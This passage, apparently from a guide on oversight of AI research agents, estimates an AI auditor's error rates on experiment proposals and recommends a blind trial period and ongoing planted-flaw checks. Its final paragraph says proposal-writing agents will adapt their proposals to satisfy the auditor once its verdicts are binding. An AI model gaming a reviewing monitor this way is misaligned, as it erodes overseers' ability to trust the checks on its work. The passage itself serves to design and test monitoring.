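The auditor has approved 42 of about 78 flawed proposals, a false-approval rate of 54 per cent, and rejected 24 of about 122 sound ones, or 20 per cent. Whether to run a proposal depends on the share judged sound within each verdict, which is about 70 per cent of approved proposals and 40 per cent of rejected ones. If running a flawed proposal does no harm beyond wasting compute, an approved proposal is worth running when *V* is more than 1.4*C*, and a rejected one when *V* is more than 2.5*C*. If a sound experiment is typically worth twice its cost, the group can follow both verdicts. If it is worth three times its cost, the group can still follow the approvals but would gain by running the low-risk rejects too. If it is worth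 only 1.2 times its cost, the auditor's approval isn't enough, and the group needs a better reviewer or a cheaper pilot.

These shares are rough because each sample has only 30 proposals. The 70 per cent could plausibly be anything from 54 to 86, so a group should combine several months of reviews before it changes a policy. It should also calculate the shares separately for each kind of experiment, since an auditor may be reliable on small training runs but poor on agent evaluations.

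A new auditor should start with a trial period in which its verdicts are not binding. People decide as before, without seeing the verdicts, and the harness records both the decisions and the verdicts. Afterwards, the group looks at the proposals on which the auditor and the people disagreed, and at how the experiments that ran turned out. The group still has to run a few of the proposals that people rejected, or it won't learn how the ones that only the auditor approved would have turned out.

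The auditor's verdicts don't count during the trial, so the agents that write proposals have no reason to adapt to it. Once the verdicts are binding, the agents will start revising their proposals to satisfy the auditor, and the error rates from the trial may no longer hold. The group should therefore keep planting flaws in proposals and checking a sample of rejections for as long as it uses the auditor.
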